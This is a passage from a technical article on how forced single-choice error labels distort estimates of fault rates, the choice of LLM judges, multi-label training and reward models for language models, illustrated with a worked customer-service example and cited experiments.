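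In the first row, every reply has one fault, so no faults went unrecorded, while in the last row every reply has both. The recorded totals are therefore only lower bounds on the true rates, assuming nobody ticked a fault that wasn't there.

The manager could ask the annotators how they choose. If they pick at random, that rules out the last row, but the share of replies with both faults could still be anything from 0 to 80%. If they follow a strict list order, the totals would be 80 and 20. The 80% for unsupported claims would be exact, because annotators would always choose that category when both faults were present, but the rate of missed instructions could still be anywhere from 20% to 100%. So the recorded labels don't determine θ without F, and usually don't determine it even with F. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, even if annotators make no mistakes, O determines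 θ only when no response set contains more than one option.

The manager needs the reverse of F, a table that gives the probability of each response set behind each recorded choice. Guerdan and colleagues write it as F′, so that θ = F′O. Under the list-order rule, half of the 80 replies recorded as U have both faults, and none of the 20 recorded as M do. Under random picking, a third of the 60 replies recorded as U and half of the 40 recorded as M have both faults. Both calculations give a total of 40 replies with both faults.

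### Choosing a judge by its agreement with people

The same gap causes trouble when developers choose a judge, a language model that rates other models' outputs. They usually compare each candidate's ratings with human labels and keep the candidate that agrees most. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that in practice this comparison relies on exact matches without correcting for chance agreement.

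Suppose the shop's annotators follow the list order, and the shop is considering two judges. Judge A detects every fault, but when a reply has both an unsupported claim and a missed instruction, it ticks the box lower on the list. Judge B stops checking once it finds an unsupported claim, so it never finds a missed instruction in the same reply.

| | Same tick as the annotators | Missed instructions reported when asked for every fault |
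|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 60 of 100 replies | 60 of 60 |
| Judge B | 100 of 100 replies | 20 of 60 |

The shop would choose Judge B, which overlooks two-thirds of the missed instructions. It would make the same choice if it used kappa, since Judge B's kappa is 1.00.

Guerdan and colleagues looked for this effect in 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. The tasks included judging whether a comment is toxic, whether a summary is fluent, and whether one statement follows from another. Each model answered one prompt that allowed a single option and another that asked for a response set, meaning every option that could reasonably apply. They then compared ways of choosing a judge by how well the chosen model decided which outputs to suppress and estimated how many outputs have some property. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with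 response sets.

When both answers are acceptable, people and models choose between them differently, and so do different models. The researchers measured how often a model that had picked the negative answer, such as "not fluent", would also have accepted the positive one. For fluency, this probability ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across models, so the same "not fluent" answer may mean rather different things depending on the model. On this task, one forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many texts were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. The problem doesn't arise every time. On one of the tasks about whether one statement follows from another, a forced-choice measure and the estimate of prevalence favoured the same judge.

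The 31% also depends on a simulation. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often a person who picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They tried the range of values they had measured in the models. When the assumed probability was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the whole spread of people's answers, did almost as well as response sets. Nobody knows the actual probability for human annotators on these tasks. Several of the models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may resolve ties differently.

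All 11 tasks concern ratings, where accepting two options means ambiguity rather than two faults, so extending the result to error categories is an inference. The mechanism should still apply because the equation doesn't depend on why two options belong to a set, but the size of the effect may differ. It could well be larger for error categories, since a clearer definition can settle many borderline ratings but can't remove a second fault.

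### Correcting the totals with a subsample

Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting both forced picks and response sets for a small part of the data. In their tests, one or two hundred paired answers were enough to choose judges almost as well as if they had known exactly how picks map to response sets. The tests were favourable because the simulated people had the same habit on every item within a task, as the correction assumed. Real annotators may follow the list for some replies and their own sense of severity for others.

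For error counts the method is simple. The team draws a random subsample of the labelled outputs and has annotators answer yes or no for every category. For each category k on the old form, it works out the share of those outputs in which category c applies. If n_k is the number of outputs recorded under k in the whole file, and q_kc is that share, the corrected total for category c is

$$N_c = \sum_k n_k\, q_{kc}$$

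The formula requires far fewer numbers than the full table F′. A form with ten categories has 1,023 possible response sets, but the formula uses only 100 shares, many of which will be close to 0 or 1.

Suppose the shop's file has grown to 10,000 flawed replies in the same proportions. Under the list-order rule, 8,000 are recorded as unsupported claims and 2,000 as missed instructions. The shop re-annotates 400 random replies, with these results:

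| Old label | Re-annotated | Contain an unsupported claim | Contain a missed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | 320 | 320 | 154 |
| Missed instruction | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The corrected total for missed instructions is 2,000 + 8,000 × 154/320 = 5,850, with a 95% margin of error of about 440 either way. The true number is 6,000. The total for unsupported claims stays at 8,000 because the check of 80 replies found no more. That result is still compatible with a rate of nearly 4%, so there could be up to about 75 more among the replies labeled as missed instructions.

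The old labels make this estimate only slightly more precise. If the shop used only the 400 new answers, it would also estimate 5,850 missed instructions, with a margin of about 480 instead of 440. The old labels help only as far as they predict the hidden fault, and a tick for "unsupported claim" is a weak predictor of whether the reply also misses an instruction. The old labels are more useful for rare categories, because a team can re-annotate extra outputs from labels that often hide a rare fault, as long as it calculates the shares separately for each label.

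The correction needs checking before it is applied to new data, even if the annotators' habits stay the same. F describes the annotators, but F′ also depends on how often the faults occur together. Suppose the model improves, and of 100 new flawed replies, 60 have only an unsupported claim, 20 have only a missed instruction and 20 have both. The list-order rule again records 80 unsupported claims and 20 missed instructions. The actual number of missed instructions has fallen from 60 to 40, but the old shares would give an estimate of about 58. A team that compares months or models therefore needs a fresh subsample for each.

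The formula also scales up any careless "yes" answers to the whole file. Each percentage point of false "yes" answers among the 8,000 replies inflates the estimate of missed instructions by 80.

The shop can't use the corrected total to fix individual labels. It knows that about 48% of the replies recorded as unsupported claims also miss an instruction, but it doesn't know which ones. This matters little for a chart, but a developer who wants to train a model to detect missed instructions has to decide what to do with each of those 8,000 replies.

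### Training on one recorded category

Computer vision researchers have studied almost the same problem. A photograph may show a dog, a sofa and a lamp, but the dataset records only the dog. In *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels*, Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2021) took four fully labelled image datasets and kept one randomly chosen correct label per image. They then trained models to predict every label. Because they still had the complete labels, they could measure how much the missing ones hurt the models' performance.

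If a developer left out the unrecorded categories, each category would have only positive examples, and the model could get a perfect result by answering "yes" to everything. *Adaptive Gradient Calibration for Single-Positive Multi-Label Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) describes the most common solution, which is to treat every unrecorded category as absent, even though some of them may apply.

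The next table gives the mean average precision of models that Cole and colleagues trained end to end. This score is higher when a model ranks images that contain an object above images that don't, and a perfect score is 100.

| Labels used in training | VOC12 (20 categories) | COCO (80) | NUS (81) | CUB (312) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 89.1 | 75.8 | 52.6 | 32.1 |
| One correct label, plus every category that is truly absent | 87.1 | 70.5 | 46.9 | 21.3 |
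| One correct label, all others treated as absent | 85.1 | 64.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| One correct label, best alternative method | 88.2 | 69.2 | 51.0 | 20.3 |

The second row is unrealistic, but it separates two sources of loss. On COCO, the model loses 5.3 points because it sees fewer positive examples and another 6.4 because the training data wrongly mark some objects as absent. The alternatives recover most of the second loss. The last row slightly overstates their performance because it reports the best of several methods on the test images.

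No method did well on CUB, where more than 30 categories apply to an average image and a single label leaves out nearly all of them. Error labels are more like the other three datasets in that respect, since the shop's replies average 1.4 faults each.

The shop is much worse off in another respect. COCO images average about three labels or fewer out of 80, so treating unrecorded categories as absent is wrong for roughly 3% of them at most. The shop's form has two categories and leaves one blank for each reply, and 40% of those blanks are wrong. A short taxonomy can therefore contain a much higher proportion of false negatives than the image datasets did, so the fairly mild losses on those datasets may not be a good guide.

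The shop has some reliable negatives, which the image researchers had given up. Replies that annotators found flawless are negatives for both categories. Under a strict list-order rule, a tick for "missed instruction" also shows that the annotator found no unsupported claim, because an unsupported claim would have taken priority. A tick for "unsupported claim" doesn't show whether the annotator also found a missed instruction, so the flawed replies include no reliable negatives for "missed instruction".

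### What the alternatives assume

Each alternative to treating unrecorded categories as absent replaces that assumption with a weaker one. Cole and colleagues tested four.

One method reduces the weight of each assumed negative to 1/(L − 1), where L is the number of categories, so that all the assumed negatives together count as much as the one recorded label. This relies on most of the blanks being true negatives. It doesn't help the shop, which has only two categories, so the weight is 1.

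Label smoothing makes the training targets less extreme. In these experiments, a recorded category had a target of 0.95 instead of 1, and an unrecorded one had 0.05 instead of 0. The method treats every blank as equally likely to be wrong, but the shop can estimate better targets from its subsample. For a reply recorded as an unsupported claim, a sensible target for "missed instruction" is about 0.48.

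Another approach drops the assumed negatives and penalises the model if its average number of predicted labels per image differs from an expected number, k. Cole and colleagues calculated k from the complete labels, which a team with a forced-choice form doesn't have, but the shop could estimate it from the subsample as (8,000 + 5,850)/10,000, or about 1.4. Used alone, this method often did no better than treating blanks as absent.

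The most elaborate method, ROLE, also needs k. It estimates the missing labels during training and adjusts them together with the model. It assumes correct labels are easier to learn than wrong ones, so the estimates should move towards the truth. ROLE recovered the hidden training labels better than label smoothing on all four datasets, but its advantage on new images was smaller and less consistent.

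Later methods mostly try to estimate the missing labels more accurately. *Pseudo Labels for Single Positive Multi-Label Learning* (Arroyo, 2023) trains a teacher model on the single labels, then trains a student model on the teacher's predictions as if they were complete labels. The student performed nearly as well as a model trained on the real complete labels. *One Positive Label is Sufficient* (2022) estimates a soft label, a number between 0 and 1, for each category. *Can Class-Priors Help Single-Positive Multi-Label Learning?* (2023) estimates how common each category is and uses those rates to correct the training loss.

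The last two papers both derive an unbiased estimate of the loss that complete labels would have given. Whether the estimate is unbiased must depend on some assumption about which label gets recorded or what the hidden labels look like. The shop's totals of 60 and 40 fit three different sets of true rates, and no formula can identify the correct set from the totals alone. Before using such a method, a developer should check whether its assumption matches the form's tie-break rule.

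### When the recorded category isn't random

Cole and colleagues kept a random label for each image, which they describe as an oversimplification. Annotators are more likely to mention a large object or a familiar one. *Understanding Label Bias in Single Positive Multi-Label Learning* (Arroyo, Perona and Cole, 2023) repeats the COCO experiment with three more realistic rules for choosing which label to keep. The first favours categories that fill more of the image, the second those near the centre, and the third those that people had spotted most often in an earlier study. The models in this experiment were simpler than those in the previous table because the researchers trained only the last layer.

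| Training method | Random | By size | By location | By how often people spot the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks treated as absent | 62.3 | 57.0 | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| Label smoothing | 64.8 | 56.7 | 62.7 | 59.8 |
| ROLE | 66.3 | 60.1 | 66.4 | 66.4 |

The rule based on size lowered the scores of these three methods the most, by 5.3 to 8.1 points, and it also eliminated the benefit of label smoothing. Arroyo and colleagues conclude that tests with random labels tend to overestimate how well a method will work in practice, although the methods rank in much the same order.

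The rule based on size probably resembles what annotators do when they tick the error that stands out most. The rule based on spotting resembles a list order, because it favors the same categories in every image. But all three rules give each object some chance of being the recorded label. A small lamp next to a large sofa will sometimes be recorded, so the training data still includes a few examples of lamps with sofas. A strict list order removes every such example, so the shop's file would contain no reply labeled "missed instruction" that also has an unsupported claim. A teacher model trained on that file could learn that the two faults never occur together, and would then repeat that mistake when filling in the missing labels.

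*Seeing Beyond the Obvious* (2026) describes a case closer to a strict rule, in which each image keeps only its most salient category, much as an annotator might keep only the most severe error. Its method adds information about what each category means, because the recorded examples mainly show the category when it dominates the image. The equivalent for error labels would be to give the model the written definition of a missed instruction as well as the labelled replies. Nobody appears to have tested these methods on error labels for AI output, so a developer can't assume that they work as well on text.

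A developer can find out with the re-annotated replies. Cole and colleagues trained on one label per image, but they chose every method's settings on a fully labelled validation set and measured the results on a fully labelled test set. The shop would also need some complete labels for these two steps, whichever method it used. It should keep part of its 400 replies out of training, because a detector tested on the old labels would score best by repeating the annotators' tie-break rule.

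## Training a reward model on error categories

Whether forced labels distort training depends on how the developer turns them into a reward, so a team has to work out how much reward its model would get for fixing one of two faults.

### Four routes from category to reward

An exclusive classifier gives every category a score, with "no fault" as one more category, and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the record names category c, the loss is

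$$-\log p_c$$

Training raises p_c at the expense of every other category.

Independent outputs answer a separate yes/no question for each category, so each probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The loss is the one for a single yes/no detector, added up over all K categories:

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\,y_k \log p_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-p_k)\,\right]$$

where y_k is 1 if the label records category k and 0 if it doesn't.

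A weighted error score gives each fault a penalty, as MQM does for translations, and adds the penalties up. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the general form, for a response y to a prompt x, as

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k,x,y)$$

Here s is the score on criterion c_k, and w_k is that criterion's weight. The scores usually come from yes/no outputs or from a language model acting as a judge, so the total misses any fault that the scoring model has not learned to detect.

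An overall preference, like the rankings used for InstructGPT, ignores categories.

### What fixing one fault earns

Suppose the shop subtracts 1 point per fault. For both the exclusive classifier and the independent outputs, the penalty is the sum of the probabilities they give to the two faults. The training data also include flawless replies, and we assume for now that the reward models learn perfectly.

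| Reward model | Both faults | One fault | No fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive classifier | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent outputs, complete labels | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent outputs, forced labels | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The exclusive classifier can score the kettle reply's two faults as 1 and 0, or as 0.5 and 0.5, but the penalty is 1 either way. The model gets no reward for correcting the 60 days to 30 if it still doesn't ask for the order number, because the penalty stays at 1. Complete labels wouldn't help, because the limit is built into the classifier.

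Independent outputs trained on complete labels subtract 2 points for the kettle reply, 1 after either repair and 0 after both. Trained on forced labels, they fail in the same way as the exclusive classifier, because every flawed reply in the file has exactly one tick. An output that has learned perfectly predicts how often annotators tick its category for replies like this one, so the predictions for any flawed reply add up to 1. The kettle reply gets 1 for the unsupported claim and 0 for the missed instruction under the list-order rule, or 0.5 for each under random picking.

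Real reward models learn imperfectly, which can reduce the problem or make it worse. An exclusive classifier usually assigns a slightly higher probability to something being wrong when an answer has two faults rather than one. If it gives each fault a score of 3 when present and −3 when absent, and gives "no fault" a score of 0, the penalties are 0.98 for two faults, 0.95 for one and 0.09 for none. Fixing the first fault lowers the penalty by 0.02, and fixing the second lowers it by 0.86.

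Independent outputs can also go wrong if the output for missed instructions detects whether a reply asks for the order number but not whether it also contains an unsupported claim. Under the list-order rule, annotators ticked "missed instruction" for only 20 of the 60 replies with that fault, so the output gives all 60 a probability of 1/3. Asking for the order number raises the reward by a third of a point, while removing an unsupported claim raises it by a whole point. If the developer also rounds each output to yes or no, as Wu and colleagues did for two of their three reward models, 1/3 becomes "no". No reply then loses points for failing to ask for the order number, so training on this reward doesn't teach a model to ask for it.

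### How often a flat reward leaves nothing to learn from

If a reply with two faults gets the same reward as a reply with one, a model can still learn to avoid both faults, because a flawless reply gets a higher reward. How well this works depends on how often the model writes a flawless reply. Many training methods, including group relative policy optimization (GRPO), sample several replies to the same prompt and learn from the differences between their rewards. If all the replies get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

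Suppose the shop samples eight replies per question, and the model avoids each of the two faults independently with the same probability. The table gives the chance that the eight penalties are not all equal.

| Chance of avoiding each fault | Penalty counts faults (2, 1, 0) | Flat penalty (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 8% |
| 30% | over 99% | 53% |
| 70% | over 99% | 99% |

The flat penalty makes most questions useless for training when the model is weak, but almost none when it is fairly good. Longer taxonomies make the problem worse because a reply must avoid every fault on the list to count as flawless.

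### When a second fault lowers the penalty

Faults usually differ in severity. Let an unsupported claim now cost 3 points and a missed instruction 1, with independent outputs that learn perfectly:

| Labels used in training | Both faults | Only the claim | Only the missed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Forced, more serious fault recorded | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Forced, one picked at random | 2 | 3 | 1 |
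| Forced, missed instruction listed first | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In the last two rows, a reply with both faults receives a smaller penalty than a reply with only the unsupported claim. Adding the request for the order number while leaving the claim in place raises the penalty from 2 to 3, or from 1 to 3. Training would therefore encourage the model to leave out the request when it invents a policy.

A tie-break rule based on severity prevents this as long as the penalties follow the same order as the severities, though fixing the lesser fault first still doesn't raise the reward. A team that can't change its labeling form should at least have annotators record the more serious fault.

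### When the rule does little harm

Forced labels matter little if faults rarely occur together, but a team should check this separately for each category. Suppose 3 of 100 flawed replies have a missed instruction, and 2 of those 3 also contain an unsupported claim. Only 2% of the replies have both faults, but if labelers must choose whichever fault comes first on a list, and unsupported claims come before missed instructions, two-thirds of the missed-instruction labels are lost. The check should use replies from the model about to be trained, since an earlier version may have made more mistakes per reply.

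The rule also can't distort a reward based only on overall preferences, or one that fails a reply for any error.

A separate overall quality score can also make up for missing categories. Suppose annotators' overall rating falls by half a point per fault, and the developer adds that rating to the flat penalty. Fixing the first of two faults then raises the reward by 0.5 points, and fixing the second raises it by 1.5.

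Overall judgements are hard to learn from, however. Wu and colleagues found that their preference-based reward model matched people's choices only 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their reward model for completeness reached 70.9% on its own comparisons. The figures come from different questions, but they suggest that a team shouldn't rely on the overall score to capture everything the categories leave out.

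### Three reward models for three kinds of error

Wu and colleagues' 2023 experiment used separate rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness. They first trained T5-large, a small language model by today's standards, on 1,000 answers written by people. Annotators then marked errors in about 2,800 of the model's answers to provide labels for the three reward models. The same annotators also compared pairs of answers so that the researchers could train a preference-based reward model as a baseline. Each task took about six minutes per question.

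| Measure | Starting model | Preference reward | Three separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of sentences without relevance errors | 51.3% | 48.2% | 51.3% |
| Sentences without factual errors | 74.9% | 78.1% | 81.6% |
| Completeness score | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

These figures are biased towards the separate rewards, because the reward models used in training also did the scoring. Human judges found the same pattern for each kind of error. When they compared 200 pairs of answers for overall quality, they preferred the model with separate rewards in 61 (30.5%) and the model with the preference reward in 49 (24.5%), and rated the rest as ties. This difference could easily be due to chance.

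Wu and colleagues also tested leaving out one reward model at a time. Without the factuality model, the share of sentences free of factual errors fell from 82.5% to 64.0%, below the starting model's 73.5%. Without the relevance model, the share of relevant text fell from 51.6% to 24.9%, and answers became 76% longer because the language model copied large amounts of source material. Training can therefore make an error more common if no reward model penalizes it. Something similar could happen to errors in a category that loses nearly all its labels to a tie-break rule, although the experiment didn't test that.

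A detector that has only become weaker acts like one with a lower weight. Lowering the weight of the relevance reward from 0.4 to 0.2 reduced the share of relevant text from 63.7% to 42.5% and raised the share of factually correct sentences from 76.0% to 86.0%. The rewards competed because answers that quote more of their sources tend to be more accurate but less relevant. A tie-break rule that weakens one detector can unintentionally shift a balance like this.

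The experiment provides little evidence about whether complete labels are better than forced ones, because the two kinds of reward differed in the feedback they used, in whether the model got a reward after each sentence or only at the end, and in the number of reward models.

The researchers excluded irrelevant sentences that nobody had fact-checked from the factuality model's loss, so the model never learned to treat such sentences as correct. During reinforcement learning, a sentence that was both irrelevant and false could therefore lose points twice.

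### Error types in mathematical reasoning

*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether recording separate error categories gives a better reward than merging them. It used PathFinder-PRM, a process reward model for mathematics, which checks each step of a solution for math errors, such as a wrong calculation or a misapplied formula, and for consistency errors, which are conflicts with the question or with earlier steps. A step can have both kinds of error.

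PathFinder-PRM processes each step twice. On the first pass it answers both yes/no questions at the same time, so neither answer can influence the other. On the second pass it receives those answers as part of its input and outputs the reward, which is its estimate of the probability that the step is correct and useful.

The training set has about 400,000 examples. Most come from a dataset in which people marked steps as good, neutral or wrong but did not record error types. A language model added the types for the wrong steps, and the researchers discarded any step that people had marked wrong but in which the model found no error.

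They then trained two reduced versions. One predicted only whether the step contained an error of any kind before estimating the reward, and the other estimated the reward without error detection.

| Version | PRMBench | ProcessBench | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two error types, then reward | 67.7 | 69.5 | 48.3 |
| One merged error type, then reward | 67.3 | 67.0 | 45.4 |
| Reward only | 64.9 | 67.6 | 45.5 |

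PRMBench tests whether a reward model detects subtle errors, and ProcessBench tests whether it finds the first wrong step. In guided search, the reward model chooses among candidate steps while another model solves a problem.

On PRMBench, merging the two types lowered the score by only 0.4 points, while removing the separate detection stage lowered it by 2.8. Nearly all the benefit came from detecting errors before estimating the reward, rather than from distinguishing their types. On the other two tests, the merged version did slightly worse than the version with no error detection.

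Pala and colleagues take the search result as evidence that error types have practical value, but that result depends on very few problems. Almost all of the 2.9-point gap comes from two competition tests. The full version solved two more problems on the 30-problem test and four more on the 40-problem test. On the other four tests, the two versions average 51.8 and 51.7. The ProcessBench result is firmer, since the merged version scored lower on all four parts of that benchmark. The paper gives one score per version, so it's unclear how much the scores would vary between training runs.

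Merging categories also differs from forcing a choice, because a merged label still correctly marks the step as having an error. If a step has both errors, a forced label would train one of the two outputs to predict that its error is absent. Even that might not affect PathFinder-PRM much, because its final reward is the probability that the step is right, which should be low whether the step has one error or two.

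### Rewards from rubrics

Many developers now write a rubric for each prompt instead of using a fixed taxonomy. The rubric lists criteria for a good response, and a language model judges each one separately. For the kettle question, the criteria might be "gives the 30-day limit" and "asks for the order number". The judge assesses both, so it doesn't have to choose between the faults. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that rubric-based rewards clearly outperformed baselines in which a judge rated responses on a single scale.

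The developer still has to combine the verdicts, and this can bring the flat reward back. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) names two common methods. One rewards the share of criteria that a response meets, and the other, all-or-nothing, rewards only responses that meet every criterion. Under the all-or-nothing method, fixing one fault in the kettle reply does not raise the reward, just as with forced labels.

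One might expect the all-or-nothing reward to work less well, but the best direct comparison found the opposite. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, using both methods. They measured the percentage of responses that met every criterion:

| Reward | Long single requests | Instructions from earlier turns | Standing instructions | Average |
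|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Share of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The benchmark uses all-or-nothing scoring, which favours a reward that does the same. A benchmark that counted faults might have given a different ranking. He et al. also suggest that partial credit adds more noise from the judge's mistakes on individual criteria. Their judge was far from perfect, with an F1 score of 0.73 against human verdicts.

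The model's starting performance may matter too. It already met every criterion about half the time on the benchmark. If it did similarly well on the training prompts, most groups of sampled answers probably contained both successes and failures. Partial credit should help more with a model that almost never meets every criterion.

None of this explains why partial credit scored eight points higher on instructions from earlier turns, or why it made the model worse on long single requests. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a better result for partial credit on 402 of the benchmark's long single requests, which had an average of 7.4 criteria each. Its reward was based on the criteria met. Perfect scores rose from 21 to 30 of the 81 validation prompts. The model improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, but still failed some about content and facts. The two experiments differ in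 too many ways to show which reward is better, and 81 prompts is a small sample.

He and colleagues' result weakens the argument from the penalty table, because it shows that a reward with no credit for the first repair can work well, at least for a model that often gets everything right. But the judge in this experiment checked every criterion before the researchers combined its verdicts, so the result doesn't show that forced labels are harmless. With forced labels, some detectors may never learn to recognize their fault properly.

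Other methods of combining verdicts fall between these two:

- A veto. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a response gets weighted partial credit, but a confirmed "pitfall", a failure that the rubric specifically warns against, cancels that credit. If the shop made unsupported claims a pitfall, asking for the order number would earn nothing until the claim was gone.
- A product. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, multiply scores for readability, relevance and how well the model has dealt with a possible factual error. If two scores are both 0.5, raising one to 1 adds 0.25 to the product, and raising the other then adds 0.5.
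- A statistical estimate. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat the pattern of verdicts as evidence about one underlying quality, much as an exam board estimates ability from a set of answers.

The last method uses a two-parameter model, which in its standard form gives the probability that a response of quality θ meets criterion k as

$$P_k(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_k(\theta-b_k)}}$$

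where b_k is the criterion's difficulty and a_k is how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. Fixing a fault always raises the estimated quality if a_k is positive, and it raises it most for the criteria that separate responses best. In Yazdani and colleagues' tests, a small model trained this way scored 1.7 points higher than one trained with ordinary GRPO, and 2.8 to 5.6 points higher on hard criteria in medicine and science.

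The method assumes that a reply becomes more likely to meet each criterion as its quality rises. Forced labels would break that assumption. After the unsupported claim is removed from the kettle reply, an annotator who follows the list order will tick "missed instruction" for the first time, so the reply would appear to fail that criterion only after it had improved.

### Collapsing complete labels and training again

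No published experiment seems to have trained otherwise identical reward models, one on forced error labels and the other on complete labels from the same annotators. This may be partly because suitable data are scarce. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) notes that HelpSteer2, one of the few high-quality datasets in which people scored responses on several qualities, has only 20,000 samples. Larger datasets mostly rely on scores from language models.

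The closest case involving text concerns toxic language. In *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), annotators chose only the most salient of 15 categories for each of about 89,000 training items. For 15,063 validation and test items, ten experts chose every category that applied, an average of 1.6 per item.

On one of the three datasets, a model with ordinary yes/no outputs, trained on single-choice labels, reached a mean average precision of 23.8 out of 100. Kou and colleagues' method, which estimates the missing labels, reached 50.3, but it also used the complete validation labels to learn how common each category was and which ones occurred together. They didn't train a model on complete labels, so their results don't show how much of the precision lost to single-choice labels their method recovered.

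Image researchers have made the full comparison, and *Seeing Beyond the Obvious* does so with fixed rules for which label to keep. These are its mean average precisions on two image collections with ordinary yes/no training:

| Labels kept | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| All | 91.7 | 79.2 |
| The category that best matches the image, according to the model CLIP | 83.6 | 62.7 |
| The category that a classifier is most confident about | 83.2 | 56.3 |
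| The category that covers the largest area | 64.8 | 46.1 |

On COCO, the loss ranges from 16.5 to 33.1 points depending only on which correct label the researchers kept. The paper's own method for handling missing labels narrowed it to between 8.4 and 20.8 points. A team can't assume that its error labels would suffer to the same degree, but it can copy the procedure:

1. Collect complete labels for flawed and flawless replies, with a yes or no for every category and a severity for every fault. After listing everything, annotators also name the fault they would have recorded on the old form. Set some of the replies aside for testing.
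2. Make several copies of the training labels and collapse each one under a different tie-break rule, such as list order, reverse list order, random choice, highest severity and the annotators' own choice. Every fault that loses a tie becomes a "no".
3. Make one more copy for each rule in which those faults are left out of the loss instead. It contains as few ticks as the collapsed copy, but no false "no" labels. Cole and colleagues made a similar comparison with images to separate the two kinds of loss.
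4. Train the same reward model on every copy and on the complete labels, with the same settings and at least three random seeds. For rules that involve chance, draw the labels afresh each time, as Arroyo and colleagues did.
5. Take about 100 test replies with two faults. For each, have someone write one version with the first fault fixed, one with the second fixed and one with both fixed. Record how much each repair raises the reward.
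6. Let each reward model choose the best of eight new replies to the same question. People who don't know which reward model made the choice then count the faults in the chosen replies.

The repaired replies test the prediction most directly. If a model trained on the complete labels gives a higher reward after the first repair and one trained on the collapsed labels doesn't, the tie-break rule has removed that increase. If leaving the hidden faults out of the loss restores it, most of the damage came from the false "no" labels. If the results differ no more between rules than between random seeds, that suggests the old form is good enough for this reward.

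The choices among eight replies show whether this matters in practice. The all-or-nothing result suggests that a flat reward may still select flawless replies whenever the model produces them, so the team should look separately at questions where none of the eight replies is flawless.

Collapsing complete labels into single causes probably understates the damage, because annotators who answer a question about every category may notice more than those who can stop after ticking one. To include this effect, the same annotators can also label some of the replies with the old single-cause form, several weeks before or after.

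Labeling is most of the work. At the six minutes per answer that Wu and colleagues' annotators needed, 2,800 answers would take 280 hours, though the shop's short replies should go much faster. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute, so the team can limit it to two reward models, one trained on the complete labels and one on labels from the tie-break rule it actually uses, and run it only if the two models' choices among the eight replies differ.

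## Training a process reward model on the first error

Process reward models such as PathFinder-PRM score every step of a solution, but developers usually train them on labels that depend only on where the first error is. These labels lose little information if a solution never recovers from a mistake. But newer language models often correct their own mistakes, so sound steps can follow wrong ones, and labelling rules differ in how they classify those steps.

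### One solution under three rules

Suppose the shop bought 40 kettles at £15 each, sold 30 of them at £25 and sold the rest at £12. It asks a language model for the profit, which is £270. The model makes an error at step 3, corrects it at step 6 and makes a new one at step 8:

| Step | What the model writes | Rule 1: wrong from the first error on | Rule 2: stop at the first error | Rule 3: follow corrections |
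|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop sold 40 kettles in two batches. | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | The first 30 brought in 30 × £25 = £750. | Right | Right | Right |
| 3 | That leaves 40 − 30 = 20 kettles. | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4 | They brought in 20 × £12 = £240. | Wrong | No label | Wrong |
| 5 | Income was £750 + £240 = £990. | Wrong | No label | Wrong |
| 6 | Wait, 40 − 30 is 10, so the rest brought in £120. | Wrong | No label | Right |
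| 7 | Income was £750 + £120 = £870. | Wrong | No label | Right |
| 8 | The kettles cost 40 × £15 = £650. | Wrong | No label | Wrong |
| 9 | Profit was £870 − £650 = £220. | Wrong | No label | Wrong |
| 10 | The answer is £220. | Wrong | No label | Wrong |

The first rule comes from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). Annotators looked for the first major mistake, meaning a step that contains an incorrect statement or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. The researchers labelled every earlier step correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect.

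Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used the second rule in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. For their dataset, PRM800K, people rated 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. They deliberately trained only on labels up to the first incorrect step. They wanted a fair comparison with labels for the final result, and stopping there meant that the step labels for a wrong solution added only the location of the first mistake. It also kept labeling costs down, because where nobody can easily check the final answer, an annotator has to look for the first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is correct.

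The third rule comes from *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025). A step that builds on an earlier error also counts as wrong, but a step that corrects the error or starts a new, sound approach counts as right.

All three rules mark step 3, which had no effect on the final answer because step 6 undid it. The decisive error, in the sense used for agent runs, is at step 8. The first rule labels step 8 wrong but gives seven other steps the same label, and the second rule stops labeling before step 8.

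### False labels and missing labels

Under the first rule, the loss pushes down the score for the correction at step 6, just as it does for step 4. The second rule leaves step 6 out of the loss, so the model has to score it by generalizing from steps with no error before them.

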